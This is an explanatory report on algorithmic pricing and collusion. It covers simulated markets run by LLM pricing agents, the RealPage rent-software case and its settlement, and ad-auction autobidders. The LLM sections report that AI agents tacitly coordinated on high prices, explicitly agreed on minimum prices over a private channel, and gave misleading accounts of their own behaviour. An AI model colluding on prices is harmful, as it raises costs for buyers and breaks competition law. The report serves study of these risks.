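When participants could override the program, its punishments lasted almost two rounds on average instead of the intended one. The program ended a punishment only after both firms had charged 1, but participants often charged more, so it recommended 1 again. When it recommended 4, many participants charged less, which started another punishment.

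### Learning programs in real use

These findings come from proofs, simulations and laboratory markets, and much less evidence comes from firms. Werner cites researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, who reported that a pricing program based on a form of Q-learning outperformed their earlier methods. A large Chinese budget hotel group uses reinforcement learning to set discounts. About 27% of repricing tools in Calzolari and Hanspach's survey are advertised as self-learning. But Zalando and Walmart combine machine learning with other optimization methods, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing.

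Werner argues that Q-learning is usually too slow to train in a live market, so a firm would train the program in a simulation and then use the finished strategy. A fixed strategy would be a stronger commitment than a program that keeps learning, but it would also be easier to exploit, and some participants did exploit it by repeatedly undercutting its price.

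## Do language models that set prices take fixed positions?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can set prices without the long training that makes Q-learning impractical in a live market. A firm can describe its goal in a paragraph, paste in recent sales figures and ask for a price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that these systems are too new to have produced much public price data. The evidence on how language models set prices therefore comes from simulated markets.

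### Small changes of wording

Fish and colleagues used the two-firm market from Calvano and colleagues' simulations, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.93. A separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 set each firm's price, and each run lasted 300 rounds. Because the model has no memory between rounds, the researchers gave it the firm's goal and cost, up to 100 rounds of past prices and sales, and its own notes from the previous round every time. The two copies could communicate only through their prices, and the researchers didn't tell them that their rival was a program.

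The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the second added that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level over 21 runs each, but prices were much higher with the first version, and profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents given the first version also answered that lower prices sell more, so the second version led to lower prices without giving agents new information about demand.

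The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes affected prices. They reset runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 0.04 on average, which is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

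Fish and colleagues also found that agents lower their prices after a rival does, which they interpret as a sign of reward and punishment. The response is weak, though. With the first version of the instructions, an agent whose rival cuts its price by 0.10 lowers its own by about 0.01 in the next round, and eventually by about 0.02 if the rival's cut is permanent. If a firm cut its price from 1.93 to 1.83 and its rival responded only that much, the firm would earn about 10% more. These are average responses to ordinary price movements, and a sudden large cut might provoke a stronger one. But if these responses are typical, a lower price would have been more profitable, and prices stayed high because the agents seldom tried one for long.

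Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The first version of the instructions again led to higher prices, but the effect was weaker, and with the second version most runs ended below the competitive price. The agents also changed their prices much more slowly. Garra estimates that, with the first version, an agent would eventually match about 95% of a rival's permanent price cut but would take about eight rounds to get halfway there. These agents updated slowly, while the GPT-4 agents were closer to holding a fixed position. Over only two or three rounds, both would show almost no reaction. Garra cautions that most prices had already settled by the rounds used for these estimates, which may make the agents look slower than they are.

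### Four companies' models in one market

GPT-4 is only one model, and competing firms may well buy models from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the market to four firms, which gives a competitive price of 1.33 and a joint-monopoly price of 2.05. The firms used the cheapest models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. Lee switched off the models' reasoning (the working-out that some models do before they answer) or set it to the lowest level available.

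Lee tested 11 kinds of market, each with four firms. In four kinds, all the firms used the same model; in six, two firms used one model and two used another; and in the last, each firm used a different model. Lee ran each kind 20 times for 200 rounds, without communication, and measured the results over the last 50 rounds. Firms had a strong incentive to undercut each other. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

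The table shows the markets where all four firms used the same model. Lee counts a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

| Model | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |

GPT's average price was well above the monopoly level, and buyers did about as badly as they would have under a cartel. GPT's negative index could suggest fierce competition, but the index measures profit, which also falls when prices are so high that customers stop buying. In 14 of the 20 GPT runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two they fell below cost. The agents' notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to rivals' prices, so the market followed whichever firm had moved last.

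Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent undercuts, and the other half settled at prices between 1.6 and 2.2. The agents described both outcomes as tacit collusion, which is a good reason not to rely on their descriptions.

### Opening high, then standing still

Every Gemini firm opened at a price of 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, even though Lee left the models' usual random variation switched on. Each model set prices for 220 firms. GPT's and DeepSeek's opening prices varied widely.

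The instructions may explain these numbers. Lee told the models that each unit cost 1.00 and that prices had to be between 0 and 5. Claude's 2.50 is the middle of the permitted range, and Gemini's 3.00 is halfway between the cost and the maximum. With no sales history, the models may have picked a middle number. Lee used only one price range, so the experiment can't confirm this.

Neither model held its opening price for long. Both lowered their prices over about the first 30 rounds and then almost stopped. The table shows how often they changed their prices, and how often they cut their price in the round after a rival newly undercut them by at least a cent.

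| | Rounds 2–30 | Rounds 31–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini: rounds with a price change | 50% | 8% |
| Gemini: cuts after being undercut | 51% | 22% |
| Claude: rounds with a price change | 27% | 3% |
| Claude: cuts after being undercut | 54% | 18% |

About a third of the Gemini firms and two fifths of the Claude firms never changed their price after round 30. After a rival's late undercut, a Gemini firm cut its price only 22% of the time, yet it was within two cents of the rival in the next round about half the time. Many of the undercuts must therefore have been tiny or short-lived. Ignoring a one-cent undercut costs a firm little when the products differ, so some of this price stability is less striking than it looks.

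The fixed prices in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs are harder to justify. All four firms opened at 3.00 and stayed there, and each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. In Lee's market, a single firm that cut its price to 2.90 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have raised its profit by about 40%. At 1.80, it would have earned about 16 times as much as at 3.00. In their notes, the agents described the situation as a stable, cooperative equilibrium from which no firm had an incentive to deviate.

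### Who pays for the high price?

On average, markets with different models were not statistically significantly less collusive than markets where every firm used the same model. Lee had expected them to be less collusive, because firms that price in different ways should find it harder to predict each other. Which models were combined mattered more than whether the market was mixed.

| Two firms each | Collusion index | First model's firms | Second model's firms |
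|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.25 | −0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | −0.48 | 0.26 |

Gemini started and stopped at higher prices than the other models, so markets with two Gemini firms tended to settle at a higher price. But Gemini earned the least of the three models that colluded. When the two models competed, Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek firms charged 1.79. That six-cent gap shifted about a quarter of the possible gain from collusion from Gemini to DeepSeek, and it lasted because Gemini rarely responded to it.

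Like the leader in Brown and MacKay's model, the Gemini firms helped their rivals more than themselves. In an all-DeepSeek market, each firm earned about 0.11 a round. In the mixed market, the Gemini firms earned about 0.15 and the DeepSeek firms about 0.19. Two firms that switched from DeepSeek to Gemini would therefore have gained, but their rivals would have gained about twice as much.

With one firm per model, the index fell to 0.02, so a single Gemini firm was not enough to keep prices high. GPT also kept markets from settling. Only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. The differences between individual combinations are less certain, because none remains statistically significant in Lee's main test after correcting for seven comparisons.

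### Commitment, or a number that nobody revises?

Nothing bound these agents to their prices, since each round was a new request and the model could have answered with any price from 0 to 5 without penalty. The agents probably kept their prices steady because the information they received had stopped changing. Lee showed each agent the last 20 rounds and the short plan and insight it had written the round before. Once prices had been steady for 20 rounds, an agent saw 20 nearly identical rows and its own advice to hold. The words "hold" or "maintain" appeared in 94% of Gemini's notes and 97% of Claude's.

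Fear of a price war is a weaker explanation here than in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Claude's notes mentioned price wars in only 4% of rounds, yet Claude's markets had the highest index of the four. DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53% of rounds, and its markets were much more competitive.

After round 30, Gemini and Claude mostly behaved as if they had made the promise of Brown and MacKay's fast firm without its threat. A rival could therefore take some of their customers and usually keep them. A firm choosing a rule to influence its rivals would be unlikely to choose this one, and it certainly wouldn't choose to stay at 3.00 when every firm at that price was giving up money it could easily have earned.

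A competitor could still plan around the habit as if it were a commitment. A firm that knew its rival used Claude Haiku 4.5 with these instructions could predict an opening price of 2.50 and little resistance to small undercuts after round 30. DeepSeek's firms profited from this, but there is no sign that they had identified the pattern. They also undercut each other when all four firms used DeepSeek.

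A more demanding test is whether an agent keeps its price when doing so becomes expensive. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where all buyers go to the cheapest firm and the highest allowed price is 0.36. In one run, a language model faced a conventional learning program that stayed just below its price and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. The language model kept its price high for about 200 rounds, but it wasn't bound to that price. It then gave it up, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

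In another run, two language-model agents competed, and one charged 0.36 in each of the last 100 rounds. The second agent matched that price two thirds of the time and otherwise charged one step less, winning every buyer when it did. The second agent earned 66% of the profit. The first still made sales when the prices were equal, so holding its price cost it less profit than in the other run, and it held that price to the end. Each example is a single run, but they suggest that these positions are not completely fixed.

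### What the agents can see

Lee concludes that collusion is a property of the model. But Bichler and colleagues got both high and competitive prices from the same kind of model by changing the information it received and how often it set a price, which limits Lee's conclusion.

In the two-firm version of Lee's market, agents that saw every past price, including the rival's, charged about the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues made both changes, limited the agents to updating every 50 rounds, and had them choose probabilities for a set of prices. With all four changes, about 13% of the gap remained. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference by itself.

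Agents that saw the full history and chose a price every round discussed the rival's behavior, such as how to avoid a price war, in 94% of their notes. Agents that worked from summaries of their own results and updated every 25 rounds did so in 34% of theirs, and mostly wrote about which prices had recently been profitable. An agent needs to see a rival's price to match it or to hold a position meant to influence the rival, so it makes sense that hiding the price weakened coordination.

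However, hiding prices doesn't reliably protect buyers. When Bichler and colleagues paired an agent given full information with one given only its own results, the second agent still made sales at high prices, so it raised its own. The first agent's high price thus influenced a rival that had no access to it, much as Brown and MacKay's rule can raise the price of a rival that responds only to its own profits. Prices moved in cycles, averaging 0.26, and the less informed agent earned 71% of the profit late in the run.

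### Unequal patience and unequal information

Keppo and colleagues tested whether coordination survives when firms have different goals. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model that reasons before it answers. Some were told to maximize long-term profit and others to focus on the short term. Two patient agents charged about 22% more than the competitive price, and two impatient ones charged about the competitive price. When a patient agent faced an impatient one, prices were about 10% above the competitive level.

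A simple model predicts the direction of this effect. Take the earlier market where each firm charges either 1.00 or 2.00. Both earn 1.00 a round at the high price and 0.75 at the low one, and a firm that undercuts earns 1.25. Suppose any cut leads both firms to charge the low price forever. If a firm values next round's profit at δ times this round's, it keeps the high price only if

1 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1.25 + 0.75 × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

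This holds when each firm's δ is at least 0.5. If one firm's δ is 0.9 and the other's is 0.3, the second, less patient firm will undercut. The first expects this and has no reason to hold a high price, so the arrangement breaks down.

Unequal information had a similar effect. When one agent saw less of its competitor's price history than the other did, prices were only 7% above the competitive level. An agent that can't tell when its rival has cheated can't credibly threaten to punish cheating. Prices also depended on the number of sellers. Three patient agents took longer to coordinate but reached prices 36% above the competitive level, while four reached 11% and five reached 3%.

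These findings seem to conflict with Lee's. Lee found that mixing models had no consistent effect and that four firms often came close to the monopoly profit. But Lee's agents differed only in their models, and all had the same goal and saw the same information. Keppo and colleagues also found that a difference in model size alone had little effect. When a larger version of the model faced a smaller one, the larger led, the smaller followed, and prices were still 21% above the competitive level. Different models can apparently coordinate if their owners give them similar instructions and data, which competing firms may well do without consulting each other.

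The findings on the number of firms are harder to reconcile. Keppo and colleagues' agents reasoned about the future, and their coordination depended on how they expected each other to respond. Lee's cheaper agents may have reached high prices mostly by starting high and not changing their prices, and doing that isn't much harder with four firms. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so this is only a possible explanation.

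### Agreements and bans

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. Using a private message channel, the agents went beyond tacit coordination and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which would be an ordinary cartel among human managers. One agent opened the discussion by writing that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

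Without the channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion too. But matching prices are weak evidence of collusion unless we also know how high they were, because identical sellers that compete hard also end up charging the same price.

In another of Anthropic's tests, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if they both do. Although the agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. Similar agents may therefore abandon cooperation together as easily as they adopt it.

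Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) examines markets where two firms choose how much to sell instead of what to charge. Language models in such markets can divide the goods between them, so that each firm has one mostly to itself. The experiment included 90 markets without rules, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and 90 with outside enforcement. The ban did not reliably reduce collusion, but under enforcement severe collusion fell from 50% of markets to 5.6%.

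The enforcement system published its rules and penalties in advance. One program checked market results for signs of collusion and another applied the penalties, but neither changed the agents' decisions. The overseer had thus made a conditional commitment that the agents could see. By contrast, a ban in the instructions carries no penalty, and an agent also told to maximize profit may give it little weight.

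Garra's results were similar, but warnings had more effect. With the instructions that had led to high prices, the agents' prices started 57% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A warning that the market was being monitored reduced this to 24%. A penalty that grew as overcharging continued reduced it to 8%. Garra didn't tell the agents about the penalty, and their notes showed no clear sign that they had noticed it, but they did see lower profits when prices stayed high.

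Adding a third seller that priced at random had the largest effect and pushed prices below the competitive level. Part of that drop came from ordinary competition from an extra seller, so the result doesn't show how much the newcomer disrupted coordination. Garra ran each version only seven times. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, agents based on GPT-5 mini also responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. Whether such an instruction works therefore seems to depend on the model and the market, which makes it a poor safeguard for a firm that can't test it first.

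### Do stronger models behave the same way?

Lee's four models were the cheapest available and did little or no reasoning, but stronger models also reach high prices. Fish and colleagues got similar results from GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, more than a generation after GPT-4, and Keppo and colleagues' main results come from a reasoning model. In preliminary tests, that model priced within 5% of the monopoly price when it had no competitor and within 5% of the competitive price in a single round, so its high prices in longer games didn't come from misunderstanding the market.

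It's less clear whether stronger models also take fixed positions. Bichler and colleagues made the most direct comparison by running GPT-5.6 Terra with and without reasoning. In the first two runs, one agent saw the full price history and the other saw a summary. Without reasoning, both agents charged the maximum of 0.36 in almost every round and split the profit equally. With a medium amount of reasoning, the price still averaged 0.34 late in the run, but the agent with the full history took 96% of the profit. In a third run, two reasoning agents with full histories took turns undercutting and restoring the high price, and the price averaged 0.29.

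These were single runs, so chance could explain some of the differences. In all three, prices stayed far above the competitive level, but the reasoning agents were quicker to take advantage of a rival that held its price. If that pattern is typical, a firm whose agent sets a high initial price and then stops reacting will do worse as its competitors' models improve, unless its agent learns to respond when a rival undercuts it.

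## What happens when competitors take prices from the same software?

When four firms in Lee's experiment all used Claude, each had its own agent, which worked only for that firm and learned about the others from their posted prices. By contrast, competing landlords in many American cities have taken rent recommendations from one company, RealPage, whose software also drew on other landlords' data.

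Pricing software can align the prices of competitors who never deal with each other. It may use information about one client to recommend prices to another, or maximize the clients' combined profit instead of each client's own. Clients who accept its recommendations by default then move their prices together without having decided to.

This can even happen by mistake. In the example market from Brown and MacKay's model, each firm sells 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × the other firm's price. Suppose both charge 1.00 and their adviser tests a price of 1.10. If it runs the test at one firm, that firm's sales fall by 0.075. If it runs the test at both, each firm's sales fall by only 0.025, because neither loses customers to the other. If the adviser treats the second result as if it were the first, it will underestimate the sales a firm loses by raising its price alone, and will recommend the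 cartel price of 2.00 to both firms.

At 2.00, though, either firm would earn more by ignoring the advice and undercutting the other. The high price lasts only if clients keep accepting recommendations they would gain by rejecting, so it matters how firmly those recommendations bind them.

### How RealPage's software set rents

RealPage has sold three pricing products. YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management, take data directly from the software landlords use to manage leases. Most users of the third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017, enter information about competitors by hand. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) estimates that landlords use these products for about 4.2 million apartments, roughly a fifth of US rentals in buildings with five or more homes.

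The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024. According to the complaint, reprinted on GovInfo, RealPage's AI Revenue Management software forecast every night how many apartments of each type a building would have vacant and how many people would apply for them. If leasing ran ahead of or behind the forecast, the software recommended a new rent. It also recommended a change when competitors' rents moved, even if the building was leasing as forecast. To decide the size of the change, it estimated, partly from competitors' signed leases, how many leases the building would gain or lose at each rent.

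The software also calculated the lowest and highest rents at similar buildings nearby. If these were $1,500 and $2,000, it would never recommend less than $1,500, but it could recommend more than $2,000. So even if a landlord had many empty apartments, the software would never recommend undercutting the cheapest competitor.

Calder-Wang and Kim quote RealPage as saying that a building's supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents. The company says it uses anonymized data to estimate how sensitive renters are to price, and that landlords may follow, change or ignore any recommendation. The claim about price sensitivity doesn't settle much, because the estimate could describe how renters respond to one building's rent or to all the clients' rents together. Calder-Wang and Kim couldn't tell from outside which the software used. The claim that landlords may ignore recommendations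 is easier to check.

### How far did a recommendation bind a landlord?

Each morning, a building's manager could accept a recommended rent, keep the previous day's or enter a different one. The complaint alleges that managers could accept many recommendations at once but had to reject them one by one, giving a written business reason each time. A RealPage pricing adviser reviewed each rejection and took any disagreement to the manager's boss.

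The manager had to do the typing and face the boss, while the landlord collected the rent. The manager therefore had a reason to accept the recommendation even when a few minutes of typing mattered little compared with the rent from an empty apartment. Like Schelling's insurance company, the manager had interests separate from the landlord's, and the manager's wish to avoid an argument helped hold the landlord to the recommendation.

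Landlords could also let the software accept its own recommendations automatically. By default, it did so when the rent moved by no more than 3% in a day and 8% in a week. This is closer to the full delegation in Normann and colleagues' experiment, although a landlord could switch it off. Multifamily Dive reports an allegation that Greystar, the largest US apartment manager, gave its standard settings for this feature to a competitor that had asked for them. If so, the competitor knew how large a change Greystar would normally accept without review.

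Estimates of how often landlords followed the recommendations vary widely. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a press report that managers accepted 80 to 90% of recommended rents. The complaint gives an average of 40 to 50% for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023, but it counts a recommendation as accepted only if the final rent was within 1% of it. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation and more than 85% were within 5%, so the press figure may have included rents that were only close to the recommendation.

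A rent within 5% of the software's recommendation can still reflect a landlord's decision to reject it. On a $1,500 apartment, 5% is $75 a month. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $25 to the average rent, so a landlord could have refused that whole increase and stayed well within 5%. By the stricter measure, landlords departed from the advice at least half the time, so it was a weak commitment for most of them. The software still influenced rents when a manager rejected its advice. The manager set one rent for each type of apartment, and the software then adjusted it for individual apartments and lease lengths, often using data on when competitors' leases would expire.

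### Better forecasts or coordinated rents?

Calder-Wang and Kim followed apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 and worked out which management companies had adopted pricing software and when. About a quarter of the buildings used it by 2019.

Software that only improves landlords' forecasts should lower rents sooner in a slump and raise them sooner in a recovery. In the recession of 2008–2010, buildings that used the software charged less than similar buildings nearby and had fewer empty apartments, so the software helped landlords respond to the market. In the recovery, they charged more and had more empty apartments, a pattern that coordination would also produce.

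Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighborhoods to distinguish between the two explanations. If the software only improves forecasts, adopters' rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings use it. If adopters coordinate, their rents should rise and occupancy should fall. Rents were higher and occupancy was lower where more buildings used the same program, while nearby buildings that used the other program made no significant difference. Higher costs in those neighborhoods could also explain this pattern, so they added a third test.

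Calder-Wang and Kim estimated renters' demand in ten cities. A typical building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 3.3% of its renters, but if all the buildings in the data do so, they lose only 1.3%. Calder-Wang and Kim used these estimates to calculate the markups landlords would choose if each maximized its own profit, and if users of the same program maximized their combined profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of a building's costs. The estimate based on the correct assumption about landlords' behavior should be unrelated to things that affect only the markup, such as how many similar buildings are nearby.

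Between 2009 and 2017, joint profit maximization among users of the same program fit better than competition. The test statistic was 2.9 for RealPage's users and 2.7 for LRO's (values above 1.96 are significant). The test found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. For 2018 and 2019, after RealPage had bought LRO, it could not distinguish full coordination among all users from competition, perhaps because RealPage still ran the programs separately.

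The $25 estimate is the gap between the two markups in 2019. Across 4.2 million apartments, it comes to $105 million a month, or about $1.3 billion a year, although the paper gives an annual figure of $1.5 billion. The amount per apartment is modest partly because about 79% of renters who leave one of these buildings move to housing outside the data, such as smaller buildings. In an article published by PYMNTS, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol suggest that high occupancy also keeps it down. When most apartments are full, a building has little room for renters who leave a more expensive competitor, so landlords have less competition to eliminate by coordinating.

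A better fit for joint profit maximization doesn't show that anyone agreed to it or programmed it. Calder-Wang and Kim list several ways it could have come about, including price tests that coincide with competitors' tests, as in the example of the confused adviser. Sharing information can also change rents while every landlord still competes. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for identifying rents that are too high to be explained by information sharing among competing landlords.

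### Advice that anyone could ignore

Hunold and Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, tested price recommendations in laboratory markets where sellers could freely reject them. In each market, three participants sold the same product to 30 buyers, who all bought from the cheapest seller. Prices ran from 1, the competitive price, to 10, the monopoly price, and the game had a 95% chance of continuing after each round. In some markets, an algorithm showed all three sellers the same recommended price every round. Participants knew that it was designed to increase their joint profit.

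A strict version recommended a price of 10 until somebody charged a different price, then 1 for three rounds, then 10 again. If the others followed this advice, a seller who charged 9 earned 270 at once but only 10 in each of the next three rounds. Allowing for the chance that the game ended early, undercutting was worth 297, compared with 371 for staying at 10. A softer version responded to unequal prices by recommending the lowest of them, and returned to 10 once all three sellers charged the same. Under that version, a seller who charged 9 earned 170 more than by staying at 10, and only 10 less in the next round.

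When the recommended price rose by 1, sellers raised their own prices by about 0.57 under the strict version and 0.22 under the soft one, though the gap between the versions had faded by the last game. But average prices were no higher with the strict version than with no advice, and they were lower with the soft one. In 86% of markets, at least one seller departed from the recommendation in the first round.

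Average prices varied more across groups of participants given the strict advice, from 1.45 to 7.96, than across groups given none, from 2.62 to 4.94. The strict advice lowered prices among sellers who said they were unwilling to punish unfair treatment.

These results suggest that a common recommendation isn't enough to keep prices high. But RealPage's clients had more reason to comply, because the software also gave them useful forecasts and made recommendations inconvenient to reject. Hunold and Werner expect recommendations to be more likely to lead to collusion when sellers have other reasons to follow them.

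### Why the law can reach a shared adviser

Most competition law forbids agreements between firms, and high prices are not illegal in themselves. A firm that programs its software to charge 92% of a rival's price has not made an agreement, even if both prices rise. Firms that share an adviser, however, have each signed a contract with it. In the United States, a plaintiff can argue that the competitors agreed with each other through the adviser (a horizontal claim) or that their separate contracts with it restrain competition (a vertical claim).

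American courts condemn straightforward price-fixing between competitors without examining its effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs harms against benefits. In the private lawsuit against RealPage, the court chose the rule of reason partly because landlords had not fully delegated their pricing to the algorithm, according to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026). The choice of legal test can therefore depend partly on how far a recommendation commits its user.

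In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, guests sued several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip for using the same pricing software. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of their case on August 15, 2025. Baker McKenzie's *United States Ninth Circuit on algorithmic pricing* (2025) explains that, under the ruling, competitors don't break the law merely by each choosing similar pricing tools. The guests had dropped one of their two claims on appeal, so the ruling covers only the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn. The full appeals court declined to rehear the case in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined on April 20, 2026, to hear it, Law360 reported.

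The two cases differ mainly in the data the software allegedly used. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithmic “Collusion” Theories* (2025) notes that the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The Justice Department accused RealPage of using landlords' confidential data in that way.

RealPage and the Justice Department filed a settlement on November 24, 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025). The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the terms, which last seven years unless the department ends them early. With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data to price a building. RealPage may train its models only on data that is at least a year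 old and doesn't come from active leases.

Other terms weaken the commitment. RealPage may not obstruct overrides or reward landlords for accepting recommendations, and each landlord must choose its own limits for automatic acceptance. The software must also let rents fall below the old floor by the same percentage as they can exceed the ceiling. In July 2026, the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with one of the landlords, Willow Bridge. The settlement would bar Willow Bridge from agreeing with competing managers to use a particular pricing product, according to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026).

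At least three states have passed laws that explicitly address pricing algorithms. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies in any industry to pricing software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. It forbids using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and separately forbids coercing anyone into adopting a recommended price. New York's law, signed in October 2025, bars landlords from knowingly setting rents with software that pools several landlords' data to make recommendations. RealPage challenged it in court a month later as a restriction on speech. Connecticut's House Bill 8002, signed in November 2025 and in force since January 1, 2026, bans algorithmic rent-setting software.

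### Should the rules go further?

The settlement may leave some causes of high rents in place. The confused adviser's error came from changing both firms' prices together, and the same error would occur if it had only one firm's sales data. LRO relied less on confidential data than RealPage's other products did, yet Calder-Wang and Kim's test favored coordination among LRO's users almost as strongly as among users of the other products. Either pooled data wasn't what raised those rents, or the test is detecting something other than coordination.

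Rules that apply only when firms have an agreement also don't cover the single fast firm in Brown and MacKay's model. A limit on how quickly software may react would address that case, because the firm needs a large speed advantage to coerce its rivals. But such limits need care, since Germany's noon rule seems to have raised petrol margins. They would also do little for renters, because rent software makes recommendations once a day and most leases last a year.

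Defenders of the software argue that it mostly does what people did before. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief* says hotel software automates the work of a revenue manager, who watches public prices and makes suggestions that others can accept or reject. The lower rents and fuller buildings during the recession support the view that such software can help tenants as well as landlords. A ban on all shared pricing software would remove that benefit. Without pooled confidential data, landlords could probably keep much of it by using their own records and public rents. The case for banning pooled confidential data and pressure to accept suggestions is therefore stronger than the case for banning the software.

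## Do automated bidders in advertising auctions commit?

Unlike landlords, who have time to refuse a recommended rent, advertisers can't review each bid. When someone opens a web page, an auction for its ad space takes a fraction of a second, and one advertiser may compete in thousands of these auctions a day. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid in a first-price auction, or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. If the two highest bids are $5 and $3, the winner pays $5 under the first rule and $3 under the second.

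A bidder in a single second-price auction can bid what the space is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. In a first-price auction, it has to bid less than that to profit, and how much less depends on what it expects others to bid.

Most advertisers can't make these decisions one auction at a time, so many use an autobidder, which is software that turns an advertiser's goal and budget into bids. The advertising platform often supplies it. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, describes the main kinds. Some maximize clicks within a daily budget, and others maximize sales while keeping the average cost per sale below a target.

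### From a target to a bid

Suppose a shop earns $8 from each sale before paying for advertising. Seven ad slots are for sale in separate second-price auctions. Each slot will bring one sale, and the shop can win them at prices of $2, $4, $6, $8, $10, $12 and $14. If the shop sets a target average advertising cost of $8 per sale, the software can buy all seven for $56, which meets the target. To do this, it has to bid more than $14 for each.

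The shop then makes no profit, because it loses as much on the three most expensive slots as it gains on the three cheapest. With a target of $4, the software would bid between $6 and $8, buy the three cheapest slots for $12 in total and leave the shop a $12 profit. A shop that wants the most profit should therefore state a target well below what a sale is worth to it.

The software also has to predict how likely each click is to lead to a sale. If the chance is 1 in 20, a bid of $7 per sale becomes 35 cents per click. For second-price auctions, Aggarwal and colleagues show that the best bids under a target are all the same multiple of the predicted value, so the software only has to find one multiplier, which it can do by trial and error. With $100 to spend over 1,000 auctions, for example, it lowers its bids slightly after an auction that costs it more than 10 cents and raises them slightly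 after one that costs less.

The target is a commitment the advertiser makes to the software, and it lasts until the advertiser changes it, but the bids aren't fixed. Suppose the shop's target is $8 and a rival starts bidding $8 for the two cheapest slots. All seven slots would now cost $66, an average of more than $8 each, so the software gives up the two most expensive ones and buys the other five for $40. The rival pays nothing for the two auctions it lost. If it was also the bidder behind the $12 and $14 prices, it now wins both of those slots and could pay little more than $10 for each. A rival that worked out the shop's predictable rule could therefore use it against the shop.

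### Misstating a goal to one's own software

An advertiser can also gain by giving its own software false information. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied repeated auctions between two no-regret learners, programs that in the long run do at least as well as the best single bid. Suppose two advertisers compete in second-price auctions for a slot that the first values at 40 cents and the second at 50 cents. If both tell their programs the truth, the first advertiser always loses. If it instead claims a value of $1, its program soon wins every auction and pays about 27 cents on average, for an average gain of about 13 cents per auction.

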